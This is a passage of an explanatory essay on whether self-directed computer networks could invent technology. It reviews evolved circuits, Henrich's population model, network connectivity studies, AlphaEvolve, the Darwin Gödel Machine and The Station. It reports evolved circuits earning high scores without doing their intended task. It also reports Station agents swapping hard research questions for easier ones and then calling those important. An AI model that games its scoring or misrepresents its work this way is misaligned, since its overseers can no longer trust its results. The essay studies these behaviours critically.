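
This reveals that a fast fan cools a machine by ten degrees.

With another sensor that recorded how busy each machine was, the network could have reached the same conclusion by comparing busy machines with other busy ones and idle machines with other idle ones. But this works only if workload has already been identified as a factor, whereas the coin toss works even if nobody has thought of it.

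A network that develops technology has another reason to intervene, because it can't observe a new device until somebody makes one. It can make and test new software by itself, for example by changing a program and timing it, but for anything else it needs some way to act on its surroundings. Cameras, microphones and thermometers alone could help it predict the weather, but not find out whether a new kind of pump works. Evolving programs might not use sensor readings, even useful ones. In network Tierra, the organisms stopped sensing, which let them copy themselves faster.

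### Senses that nobody designed

Whoever builds the network also chooses its sensors, and so decides what kinds of information it can receive. Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, observes that organisms in most artificial evolutionary systems can't evolve ways of interacting with their environment beyond those the designer provided. *Metasensor* (2024), a proposal for robots whose sensors could evolve, similarly argues that much of what researchers call sensor evolution in robotics is only a choice among the parts in a designer's library.

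Animals have acquired senses much more freely, often by reusing existing parts. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell) describes how a gill bone in fish later propped up the jaw and eventually became part of the ear. Existing senses can also take on new uses. *Informational drives for sensor evolution* (Van Dijk and Polani) gives the example of bats, which use hearing for tasks that other animals do by sight.

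Bird and Layzell knew of only two artificial devices that had acquired sensors in a comparable way. The British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated the first in 1958. He passed electric current through a solution of metal salts, which made metal threads grow between the electrodes. When he supplied more current each time the threads responded to sound, they grew into a crude electrochemical "ear", even though the solution contained no microphone. The theorist Peter Cariani later used Pask's ear as an example of a device that builds its own sensors. Pask still decided which responses to reward, so the device was not self-directed.

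The second device came about by accident. Paul Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. His target was 25,000 times a second, using ten transistors and no capacitors. An evolutionary algorithm set the switches that connected the transistors on a circuit board, and scored each physical circuit on its measured output. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so Layzell also gave credit for a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

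Some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had apparently been picking up and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond test to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. Layzell hadn't supplied a radio receiver or listed radio waves among the things a circuit might detect.

Other circuits depended on equally unexpected features of the laboratory. Some stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while Layzell's oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to ground through the instrument.

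Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly produce a new sense in this way. Its programmer has to specify how each outside influence affects the sensors and leave out most of the world to keep the computation manageable. If the programmer leaves out radio waves, no simulated circuit can evolve to receive them. Pask's ear and the evolved radio both developed in real surroundings, from parts that had no fixed function and responded to many kinds of influence.

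However, the circuits were of little use as radios. They earned high scores without doing the job Layzell wanted. The result shows that evolution can open a new channel to the outside world, but not that it will use the channel to learn anything.

Ordinary computers would make even this difficult. Engineers design digital chips so that small electrical disturbances don't turn a 0 into a 1, and this also stops most outside influences from affecting a program. A network of such machines would be limited to the sensors people gave it unless it could change its hardware. It could still find new uses for old readings. Recordings from a microphone installed to detect intruders might also show that a fan is wearing out. The data processing inequality allows such discoveries because the information was already in the readings.

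## Do more computers and more connections help?

A network can grow by adding machines or by adding links between existing machines. Ray doubted that more space alone would end Tierra's stasis, and in Channon's Geb, complexity rose only logarithmically with the world's size. Anthropologists have studied the related question of why some human societies lost technologies their ancestors had.

### What Tasmania lost

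Rising seas separated Tasmania from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had once made bone tools, but these disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) attributes the losses to isolation, which left each Tasmanian with fewer people to learn from.

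In his model, N people each have some level of skill at a craft, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copiers fall short, but a few do better than their model through luck or experiment. Their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The average skill then changes in each generation by

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

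Here z̄ is the average skill, α is how far the typical copier falls short of the person copied, β measures how widely copiers differ from one another, ln is the natural logarithm, and 0.577 is a mathematical constant.

The formula follows from two facts about the Gumbel curve. Its average is 0.577β above its peak, and the best of N draws is, on average, β ln N above that average. If the best person now has skill z, the copiers' curve peaks at z − α, so the best copier will on average have skill z − α + β(0.577 + ln N). The average copier is about β ln N below the best in every generation, so the average changes by the same amount as the best.

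Skill holds steady when the change is zero, which gives a critical population of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

The required population is about 83 people for a fairly easy skill with α/β = 5 and about 1,670 for a harder one with α/β = 8. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the required population by 2.7.

A shrinking population therefore loses its hardest skills first. If N falls from 4,000 to 1,000, with β = 1, the easier skill still improves, by 2.5 units a generation instead of 3.9, but the harder one goes from gaining 0.9 to losing 0.5. Henrich estimates N for Tasmania at about 800, because only some of its roughly 4,000 inhabitants would have been learning a given craft. By his formula, 800 learners can maintain skills with α/β up to about 7.3. This would fit a record in which stone tools continued and even improved a little while bone tools vanished.

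Computers, unlike people, can copy a program without errors. α and β are then both zero, so the change is zero for any N, and programs neither worsen nor improve until something introduces variation. A network that archives its best programs can also return to them after a bad generation. Even a small network that does this shouldn't lose technology as Tasmania did, though it may find improvements slowly. Copying errors matter again when one language-model agent has to learn a method from another's written notes.

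The formula also suggests how much extra machines might help when there is variation. Increasing the number of learners a thousandfold, from a thousand to a million, raises the term in brackets from 7.5 to 14.4, which is less than double. The exact figure depends on the Gumbel curve, and *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* cites an objection that Henrich's result may depend heavily on that choice. The benefit is smaller with an ordinary bell curve, where the best of a million draws lies about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.2 for the best of a thousand.

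### The dispute over population size

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) first object to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. They take studies of small societies to suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. In simulations, population size and skill were not linked when people learned only from a parent or copied whatever most people did. When people copied others at random, the link appeared only within a certain range of population sizes.

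They also doubt that a drop in skill must lead to simpler technology, as Henrich's account requires. If people who used to catch 100 fish a day with nets now catch 90, they might keep their nets and practise more, trade more, or accept the smaller catch, especially if there are fewer people to feed.

In their reply, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, point out that the 2004 paper had already mixed the two kinds of learning. If people copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change becomes

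Δz̄ = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)].

Progress is slower, but the critical population stays the same as long as p is above zero. In the cited studies, foragers learn first from their parents and later from more successful people.

The formula is a weaker defence than it looks, because p multiplies the loss as well as the gain. Setting p to zero gives no change, so the formula assumes that children lose nothing, on average, when they learn from their parents. If they do lose something, the critical population is larger. Learning only from parents is still an extreme case, as the reply points out.

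Field evidence is mixed. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. Other studies by Collard and his co-workers found no significant link. Henrich and colleagues answer that these studies counted the people in each group, whereas the theory concerns everyone who shares information, including neighbours from other groups. That is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test, since there are no full records of who learned from whom. Henrich and colleagues put more weight on laboratory experiments, several of which found that the size and connectedness of a group affected how much skill it accumulated.

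"Copy the best" is a more reasonable assumption for a computer network than for people, because programs can search a whole archive by score if an evaluator produces meaningful scores. But N then stands for the number of variants each learner can compare, which may be far smaller than the number of machines. The two numbers were the same in the original model because everyone could learn from everyone. Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, divided the population into groups and gave each learner a realistically small circle of contacts. Total population then had little effect on average skill under a wide range of conditions, and the size of the circle and the rate of copying errors usually mattered more.

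The kind of technology matters too. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) used Herbert Simon's definition of complexity, which depends on how strongly the parts of a thing affect one another. They found that population size played a much more limited role under this definition. Many machines and programs are complex in this sense, because changing one part forces changes in others.

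But size matters more when inventions can be combined. *Greater than the sum of its parts* models separate populations that invent things on their own, with migrants bringing the inventions together to produce new ones. The number of cultural traits grows as a polynomial in population size, so a small increase in population can add disproportionately many traits. Possible pairings multiply, as they did in Kauffman's flask of chemicals. The model only predicts the number of traits, though, and a network would still have to find out which combinations work.

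### Too many connections

When every machine is linked to every other, each has access to the best solution so far, and all of them may copy it. The less successful alternatives then disappear before any machine has developed them. So even if learning from others helps, linking every machine to every other may not be best.

Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested how connections affect groups of people in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). Groups of equal size worked on a computer-based task with several possible lines of development. In some groups, each person could learn from everyone else, while in others they could learn from only part of the group at a time. Fully connected groups quickly lost variety in their solutions because people copied whoever was doing well. Partly connected groups kept more kinds of solution and went on to produce complex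 ones that no fully connected group reached.

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a problem has two equally promising routes, that people who can see one another all settle on the same one, and that the best invention needs results from both. Six fully connected people always end up with one route. Three separate pairs choose independently, so the chance that both routes survive is

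1 − 2 × (1/2)³ = 75%.

With ten separate pairs it is 99.8%. The pairs must eventually share what they found, of course, or nobody can combine the two results.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman had found a similar trade-off by simulation in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Each of their agents held a row of 0s and 1s as its solution to a problem. It looked at its neighbours' solutions and copied the best if that was better than its own. Otherwise it tried changing a digit and kept the change if it helped. Because the value of one digit depended on several others, many solutions were dead ends that no single change could improve. Well-connected networks did better at first, but poorly connected ones did better in the long run because their agents explored more before settling on the same solution.

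This reason for keeping agents apart doesn't apply to easy problems. The problem of the twenty switches with a dial has no dead ends, so agents lose nothing by copying the leader at once.

People don't always behave like Lazer and Friedman's agents either. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), had groups of 16 people search for the best spots on a hidden landscape. The landscape should have favoured slow networks, but fast networks did better. The best amount of contact evidently depends on how members explore and copy, as well as on the problem.

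Programmers of evolutionary algorithms have long used a form of partial connection called the island model. They divide the candidates into separate populations and occasionally let a few individuals move between them. In the earlier procedure, which deletes the worse half of a hundred candidates and copies the rest, one clearly superior candidate and its descendants can fill all hundred places in seven cycles. If the hundred are split into ten islands in a ring, with one migrant passing to the next island every 50 cycles, the candidate's descendants need nine migrations, or about 450 cycles, to reach the last island. This gives the other islands much longer to find something different. Without any migration, each island would be a small population working alone.

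Groups of language models also seem to benefit from limited contact. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), Nisioti and colleagues had groups of models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items such as water and earth to make new ones. Groups whose connections changed over time did better than fully connected ones. *TerraLingua* cites this result as a parallel with human cultural evolution. However, the game's designers had already decided which combinations would work, so the models could only discover inventions from a fixed list.

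### Notes that outlive their writers

*TerraLingua* tested a different kind of connection, between agents that live at different times. A run starts with 20 language-model agents on a 50-by-50 grid and lasts up to 3,000 steps. Each agent begins with 50 units of energy, uses some at every step, and must find food to replace it. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. Before then, it can use energy to produce a child with a slightly altered personality.

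An agent carries over only a short note to itself from one step to the next, and the language model behind it never changes. Later generations can learn from earlier ones only through messages or through the written artifacts, which other agents can read, edit, carry or destroy. Nobody gives the agents a task, though the standard instructions contain minimal guidance.

To find out what artifacts contribute, the researchers ran a version in which agents could write them but not perceive them afterwards. They ran each version five times. The table gives averages for novelty and complexity, using the paper's own measures.

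| | Readable artifacts | Unreadable artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the population lasted | 1,671 | 2,251 |
| Artifacts per agent | 5.31 | 3.29 |
| Share of artifacts rated highly novel | 0.21% | 0.12% |
| Complexity of artifacts | 0.68 | 0.60 |

When agents could read artifacts, they extended and combined them. The longest line of descent in a standard run averaged 175 artifacts. Lines stayed short when agents couldn't read artifacts, but the set-up nearly guaranteed that, because agents can't build on something they can't see. The differences in output and complexity are more informative. Agents that couldn't read artifacts also formed more communities, and looser ones, with less division of labour.

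Yet the populations that couldn't read artifacts lasted longer. The paper suggests this was because the agents had less to think about. With only five runs, the difference may not be reliable, but it still weakens the case for calling these artifacts technology, since useful tools should have helped the agents survive. One artifact, the "Energy Sharing Hub", included instructions to activate it to transfer 10 units of energy, and it scored 4 out of 5 for novelty. It couldn't transfer anything, because artifacts in this world are only text, and agents had a separate action for giving energy away. Some artifacts were useful, such as path markers that later agents followed to find food.

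More information didn't necessarily help, either. When agents could see the previous 20 steps instead of one, their populations lasted only 755 steps on average and each agent produced fewer artifacts. Agents urged to be creative wrote 9.62 artifacts each but neglected to eat, and died out after about 108 steps.

*TerraLingua* didn't vary the starting number of agents, so it can't show what a larger society would do. Moltbook, a public discussion forum for language-model agents that opened in January 2026, offers a rough idea. David Holtz's *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examined the forum's first few days, when about 6,000 agents were active. Only a few links separated most pairs of agents, much as in human social networks, but more than 90% of comments received no reply. About a third of all messages were exact copies of a few texts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent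 Society?* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook changed very little in response to one another.

Moltbook shows that thousands of agents can share a forum while hardly building on one another's contributions. Even a long exchange may not help much, given the semantic collapse that Kong and colleagues found in closed conversations. However, Moltbook is not a self-directed network, because people set up the agents and can tell them what to post, and the forum did not require the agents to invent anything.

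### A theorem about networks of random programs

*Emergence of complex data from simple local rules in a network game* (Abrahão, Wehmuth and Ziviani, 2020) presents a mathematical result about a network in which every machine starts with a randomly generated program. Each program outputs a whole number, and larger numbers count as better. In every later round, each machine compares its number with its neighbours' and adopts the largest. The machines do nothing else, so the network only spreads the best number that the random programs produced at the start.

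The theorem compares the algorithmic complexity of a machine's output in the network with that of what it would have produced alone. Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. If results spread quickly enough, the average gain in complexity grows without limit as the number of machines increases. One sufficient condition is that the number of steps between the most distant machines grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of machines.

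As a rough estimate, a program that depends on n particular bits turns up about once in 2^n random tries. A thousand random programs can therefore be expected to include one with about 10 such bits, a million one with about 20, and a billion one with about 30. An isolated machine usually has a much simpler program, but a network shares the best one with every machine. Each doubling of the network adds only about one bit to the best program, so growth is unlimited but extremely slow. It is logarithmic, like the benefit of population size in Henrich's formula.

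Copying doesn't have to be perfect. *Emergent Open-Endedness from Contagion of the Fittest* (Abrahão, Wehmuth and Ziviani, 2018) treats the best result like an infection that machines sometimes fail to catch and sometimes recover from. The gain still grows without limit if the share of infected machines settles at a high enough level, as it can in networks where a few machines have very many links.

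*Algorithmic Networks* (Abrahão, Wehmuth and Ziviani, 2018) assumes that communication uses no resources and that the machines can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish, which no ordinary computer can do. No real network could satisfy these assumptions. The theorem is about adding machines, not about leaving a network running. A network of fixed size spreads its best number until every machine has it, and then stops improving.

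Above all, algorithmic complexity does not measure usefulness. A million random bits almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, since no program much shorter than the bits can produce them, but they are useless. A good sorting routine is useful even though it fits into a few lines. In this game, a machine wins by naming a bigger number, and a number can be enormous and hard to compute without helping anyone make anything. The theorem proves that connection can spread rare finds through a population, but not that those finds would be useful.

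### Repeating evolution by brute force

A network with enough computing power might not need an efficient method. Evolution on Earth eventually produced engineers, so one could try to estimate how much computing repeating that process would take.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, made such an estimate in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She was trying to predict when companies could afford to train very capable AI, and used evolution as one of several reference points. Most animals in evolutionary history were tiny, so she assumed an average of about 10^21 animals alive at once, each with a nervous system that performs the equivalent of 10^4 operations a second. Over roughly a billion years, or somewhat more than 10^16 seconds, the total is about

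10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations.

The largest clusters today have roughly a million advanced AI chips. If each chip runs at 10^15 operations a second, the cluster performs 10^21 operations a second. It would need 10^20 seconds to perform 10^41 operations, or about 3 trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe. Finishing in ten years would take about 300 billion such clusters.

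The estimate is extremely uncertain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom estimated that repeating the evolution of nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations in total. Even the lowest total would take the same cluster about 10 billion years.

Cotra's figure may be much too low, because it covers only what happens inside nervous systems and leaves out bodies, weather, food and everything else that made some animals more successful than others. It also starts after life had been evolving for billions of years. Carl Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone on it to make such estimates. We therefore can't infer from our own existence whether evolution usually produces intelligence with that much computation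 or whether Earth was extraordinarily lucky.

The figure of 10^41 operations may also be much too high. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and small animals used nearly all of those operations to find food and avoid danger. Engineers could leave out most of that, use shorter generations, and reward intermediate steps. But the more computation they save this way, the more of the answer they supply themselves, as Arthur and Polak did with their short list of needs.

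For the blind start, births may be a better basis for comparison than operations in nervous systems, since self-copying programs have no nervous systems. William Whitman and colleagues estimated in *Prokaryotes: The unseen majority* (1998) that bacteria and similar single-celled organisms produce about 1.7 × 10^30 new cells a year. The wafer-sized chip on which Moreno and colleagues ran their placeholder organisms produced about 10^15 births in ten minutes, a rate of about 6 × 10^19 a year. Matching the estimate for single-celled life would take nearly 30 billion of these chips, and each placeholder was vastly simpler than a bacterium.

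## What have language models that rewrite programs achieved?

*Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (Yampolskiy, 2018) reviewed the best results of evolutionary algorithms and found no case in which evolution had produced non-trivial software from scratch without human help. Yampolskiy called a program non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. "From scratch" meant that the search could use existing libraries but could not start from an earlier version of the same program. One system he criticised, AI Programmer, took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" and about six million to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". He concluded that the problem takes too much computation, which agrees with the estimates for repeating evolution by brute force.

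Computers are faster than they were in 2018, but not nearly fast enough to remove that obstacle. Language models now write the variants, which is a bigger change.

### Mutations that a programmer might have written

In Tierra, mutations flipped bits without regard to what the program did. In most ordinary programming languages, such changes often break the program, and even one missing bracket can stop it from running. A language model reads the program and writes a change that a person might have made, such as replacing a slow search with a faster one and adjusting every line that depended on it.

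A language model helps most when an improvement needs several changes at once. Suppose an improvement takes five particular edits, none of which helps alone, and random mutation makes each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. It would then make all five together about once in 10^15 tries. If the edits make up a trick that programmers have often written about, a language model might propose it within a hundred tries. The advantage shrinks when nobody has written about anything similar.

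Many proposals still fail. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, tested agents on ten machine-learning competitions. With GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, 45.0% of attempts ran and produced a valid score, compared with 26.2% for the smaller model Qwen3-32B. These were complete solutions to demanding tasks, though, and small changes to a program that already works should fail less often.

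### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. The user gives it a description of the problem, a first program (which can be very naive), and an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve puts some of the better programs found so far into a prompt, and language models propose changes to them. It then runs and scores the new programs and adds the best correct ones to its database. To keep the programs varied, it can use separate island populations or a grid of niches like the one in the Core War experiment.

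The kissing number problem shows what a good evaluator looks like. The problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 6 for circles on a flat surface and 12 for ordinary balls, but in most higher dimensions mathematicians know only a lower and an upper bound. Anyone who finds a valid arrangement of N spheres has proved that the answer is at least N. Let uᵢ be an arrow of length 1 pointing from the centre towards sphere i. Two spheres don't overlap if the angle between their arrows is at least 60°, so an arrangement is valid if

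uᵢ · uⱼ ≤ 1/2 for every pair i ≠ j.

AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593. Checking 593 spheres means testing 175,528 pairs, which takes a computer a fraction of a second, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

The mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov set the previous record of 592. According to the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology's article *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, he narrowed the search by considering only highly symmetrical arrangements. He thought the bound in eleven dimensions was still weak and could go well beyond 600. By May 2026, agents on a public platform had reached 604, partly by borrowing ideas from one another's submissions.

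Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, report new lower bounds in nineteen further dimensions, from 25 to 55, using Qiushi Engine, a system of many agents. The bound in 55 dimensions is 53,301,140 spheres, which form more than 10^15 pairs. Each result therefore comes with an explicit mathematical argument and a finite set of facts that others can check independently.

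AlphaEvolve has also produced methods that people can use. Novikov and colleagues, in the 2025 paper that introduced it, describe a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. A method from 1969 does it with 49. The new method also works when each entry is itself a table, so the saving compounds. For tables with 1,024 rows and columns, it applies at five levels and needs

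(48/49)^5 ≈ 0.90

times as many multiplications, or about 10% fewer. The team also reports that AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, the family of models that powers AlphaEvolve itself. The second improvement shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. These are Google's own figures, but the test is a good one, because a program either saves machine time or it doesn't.

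AlphaEvolve can also speed up part of an evaluator. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used it to find structures that prove some optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Checking each candidate was slow, so they had AlphaEvolve evolve a checking program that was in some cases 10,000 times faster. People had already decided what counted as correct, and the researchers confirmed the final structures with the original slow method.

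People write AlphaEvolve's evaluators, and this can be most of the work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies the system to many mathematical problems, describes the evaluator as "typically provided by the user". According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often noticed what they had failed to specify only when they saw its first results.

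A programmer still supplied the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator in May 2026, when *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to code that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. The loop is no longer unusual. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

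### Agents that edit themselves

AlphaEvolve improves programs for its users. A system might improve faster if it could also improve its own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite itself whenever it could prove the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for most real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

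The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the Python program that surrounds it. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent examines records of its performance on coding tasks, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then gives the copy a coding test and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

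The system favours parents that score well but have few children. A simplified version of the rule would be

weight = score ÷ (1 + number of children).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and already has nine children gets a weight of 5. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 30, so the system is six times as likely to choose it as a parent. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being chosen.

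Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems from Python projects, and an agent solves one if its changes pass the tests. Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. The first agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included a better editing tool and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

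Two control experiments tested why this worked. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so better agents never used their abilities to produce the next generation. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made later improvements harder. The full system did better than both. The line of descent leading to its best SWE-bench agent twice included an agent that scored below its parent, much as the Avida lineage that led to EQU included a harmful mutation.

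Some of the gain depends on the choice of tasks. During the Polyglot run, the system tested its agents on only 50 tasks. The best agent scored 38.0% on those tasks and 30.7% on the full benchmark. Scores often drop like this when one picks the top scorer from many candidates, because the winner usually has some luck on the tasks used to pick it.

Tests that played no part in the selection are more informative. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's 14.2%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from the first agent's 20.0%, but that smaller gain could be chance. The best SWE-bench agent also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. So the agents had found some methods that were useful beyond the test used to select them.

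OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of SWE-bench's problems during training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, out of the 500 in the version that Zhang and colleagues used. It found that at least 59.4% of the 138 (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. These flaws make the 50% score hard to interpret as a measure of skill. They cast less doubt on the improvement, because the first and last agents used the same language model and had the same chance to reproduce solutions from its training data. Better tools might still have helped the model use those solutions, so the Polyglot result is more reliable evidence.

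The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only part of itself. Its language models and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed the same throughout. People wrote both benchmarks. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would have kept improving.

### Rewriting the method of improvement

A good programmer isn't necessarily a good ancestor. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the systems covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore judges an agent by its whole clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. Suppose that agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its three children solve 24, 21 and 24. Agent B solves only 24, but its children solve 30, 33 and 36. Each clade has made 240 attempts, and the success rates are

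A: 99/240 = 41%, B: 123/240 = 51%.

A system that used only individual scores would choose A as a parent, while the clade measure ranks B higher. The clade measure is a sensible way to value stepping stones because it credits an agent for its descendants' scores. But those are benchmark scores, so the people who wrote the benchmarks also wrote the evaluator.

The original Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on its agents' task being programming. Modifying an agent is programming too, so an agent that gets better at the task usually gets better at modifying itself. An agent whose task was to judge scientific papers could become excellent at that without getting any better at rewriting its code.

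Meta's hyperagents, from 2026, address this by combining the part that does the task and the part that makes modifications into one program that the agent can edit in full. An agent can then change how it looks for improvements, for instance by keeping better records of what it has tried. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), which places hyperagents in the history of self-improving programs, reports gains across several kinds of task and calls the resulting systems "fully open-ended". That description seems too generous, because people still supplied the tasks and the scoring methods, and a system that rewrites its search method doesn't gain new goals by doing so.

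### Agents without a coordinator

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine each have a central procedure that decides which program to work on next. The Station, an environment built by Stephen Chung and Wenyu Du, instead lets several agents choose what to research. The agents run experiments, talk to one another, and publish papers in an internal library that they can draw on in later work. They use language models from different companies, which should make them less likely to have the same ideas.

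In August 2026 its developers reported a study of twelve mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's catalogue and two others. The agents obtained new results on five. They found new 604-sphere arrangements for the eleven-dimensional kissing problem and an infinite family of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in finite number systems. They also set records on two more problems and improved a lower bound in a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agents also wrote theorems explaining why their constructions work. Such explanations would help a network that builds on its own results, because they may apply to the next problem even when a list of coordinates does not.

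The agents had a good deal of freedom in these experiments, but people chose the problems and therefore the measure of success. In *The Station*, Chung and Du (2025) also ran a version without an objective, and the agents developed their own culture and fell into "collective delusions". This version is closer to a self-directed network than any of the successful ones, and its failure resembles the semantic collapse of models that only talk to one another.

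In a later study, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested an intermediate case, in which agents have a research question but no score. They took three recent papers on neural networks and gave the agents each paper's main question and experimental materials, but not its findings. Six agents worked on each question for 300 turns without internet access or human intervention. The researchers had divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts beforehand, and another language model judged how many of these parts appeared in the agents' final report. Human experts who checked some of its judgements largely agreed with them.

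The Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. Codex Multiagent-v2, an OpenAI system in which one agent assigns work to others, recovered 15.4%, and AI Scientist-v2, which coordinates its experiments centrally, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6% depending on the model. Some of these papers might have been in the models' training data, but the other two systems used the same models, so memorization can't explain most of the difference.

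Without a score, the agents tended to drop hard questions for easier ones and then describe the easy ones as important. Du and Chung countered this with a supervisor agent that made the others stick to their proposals for a minimum period. They also added regular pauses in which each agent had to assess its own work as a human researcher might. On one task, removing both measures lowered the share of recovered findings from 75.8% to 57.9%.

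The Station did worst, at 41.9%, on a question about how a certain kind of neural network represents time and forgets old information. The agents had to train the networks themselves, and they often concentrated on improving the networks' memory, in effect replacing a question that had no score with one that did. Du and Chung also found that the agents spent considerable effort on matters that human researchers consider uninteresting. People wrote the questions and the standard for judging the answers, but the agents never saw that standard. During a run, they decided what was worth pursuing using judgement they had learned from human writing.

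### New solutions and better ones

It would be encouraging if unusual ideas tended to be good ones, because a system could then make progress just by looking for novelty. Bhushan and colleagues tested this on their ten competitions, which came from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction programs. They compared the agents' solutions with between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions to each task. To measure usefulness, they placed each solution's score on a scale between a sample entry and the best human entry:

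impact = (score − sample) ÷ (best human − sample).

If the sample scores 0.50 and the best human 0.90, an agent that scores 0.80 has an impact of 0.75.

The agents' solutions were more novel than those of human medal winners, but they scored lower. The medal winners wrote these solutions after the competitions had ended, when they could learn from what had worked for others, so it isn't surprising that theirs were more conventional. Within a run, the agents' scores rose as they refined their programs, while each new attempt differed less from earlier ones, and the researchers found no reliable link between novelty and performance. Human competitors showed the same pattern. The experiment used models from 2025 and allowed at most ten completed solutions per run, so it is weak evidence of what a stronger model could do in a year. People wrote the evaluator, which was each competition's own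 scoring rule.

Program searches also plateau. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExpEvolve* that language models in systems like AlphaEvolve mostly make low-level changes, such as adjusting a number, and seldom change the underlying idea. A search that treats programs as unrelated has to try almost all of them. But if the score depends on a few features that many programs share, each test also gives information about untried programs.

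The twenty switches illustrate the difference. They have about a million settings, and with no shared structure the number of tests grows in proportion to that million. If each switch adds its own fixed amount to the score, the theorem that Chen and colleagues prove makes the number grow only in proportion to

20 × ln(2^20) ≈ 277,

leaving aside factors for noise and the accuracy required. A real program doesn't come with labelled switches, so the system must first work out which features matter.

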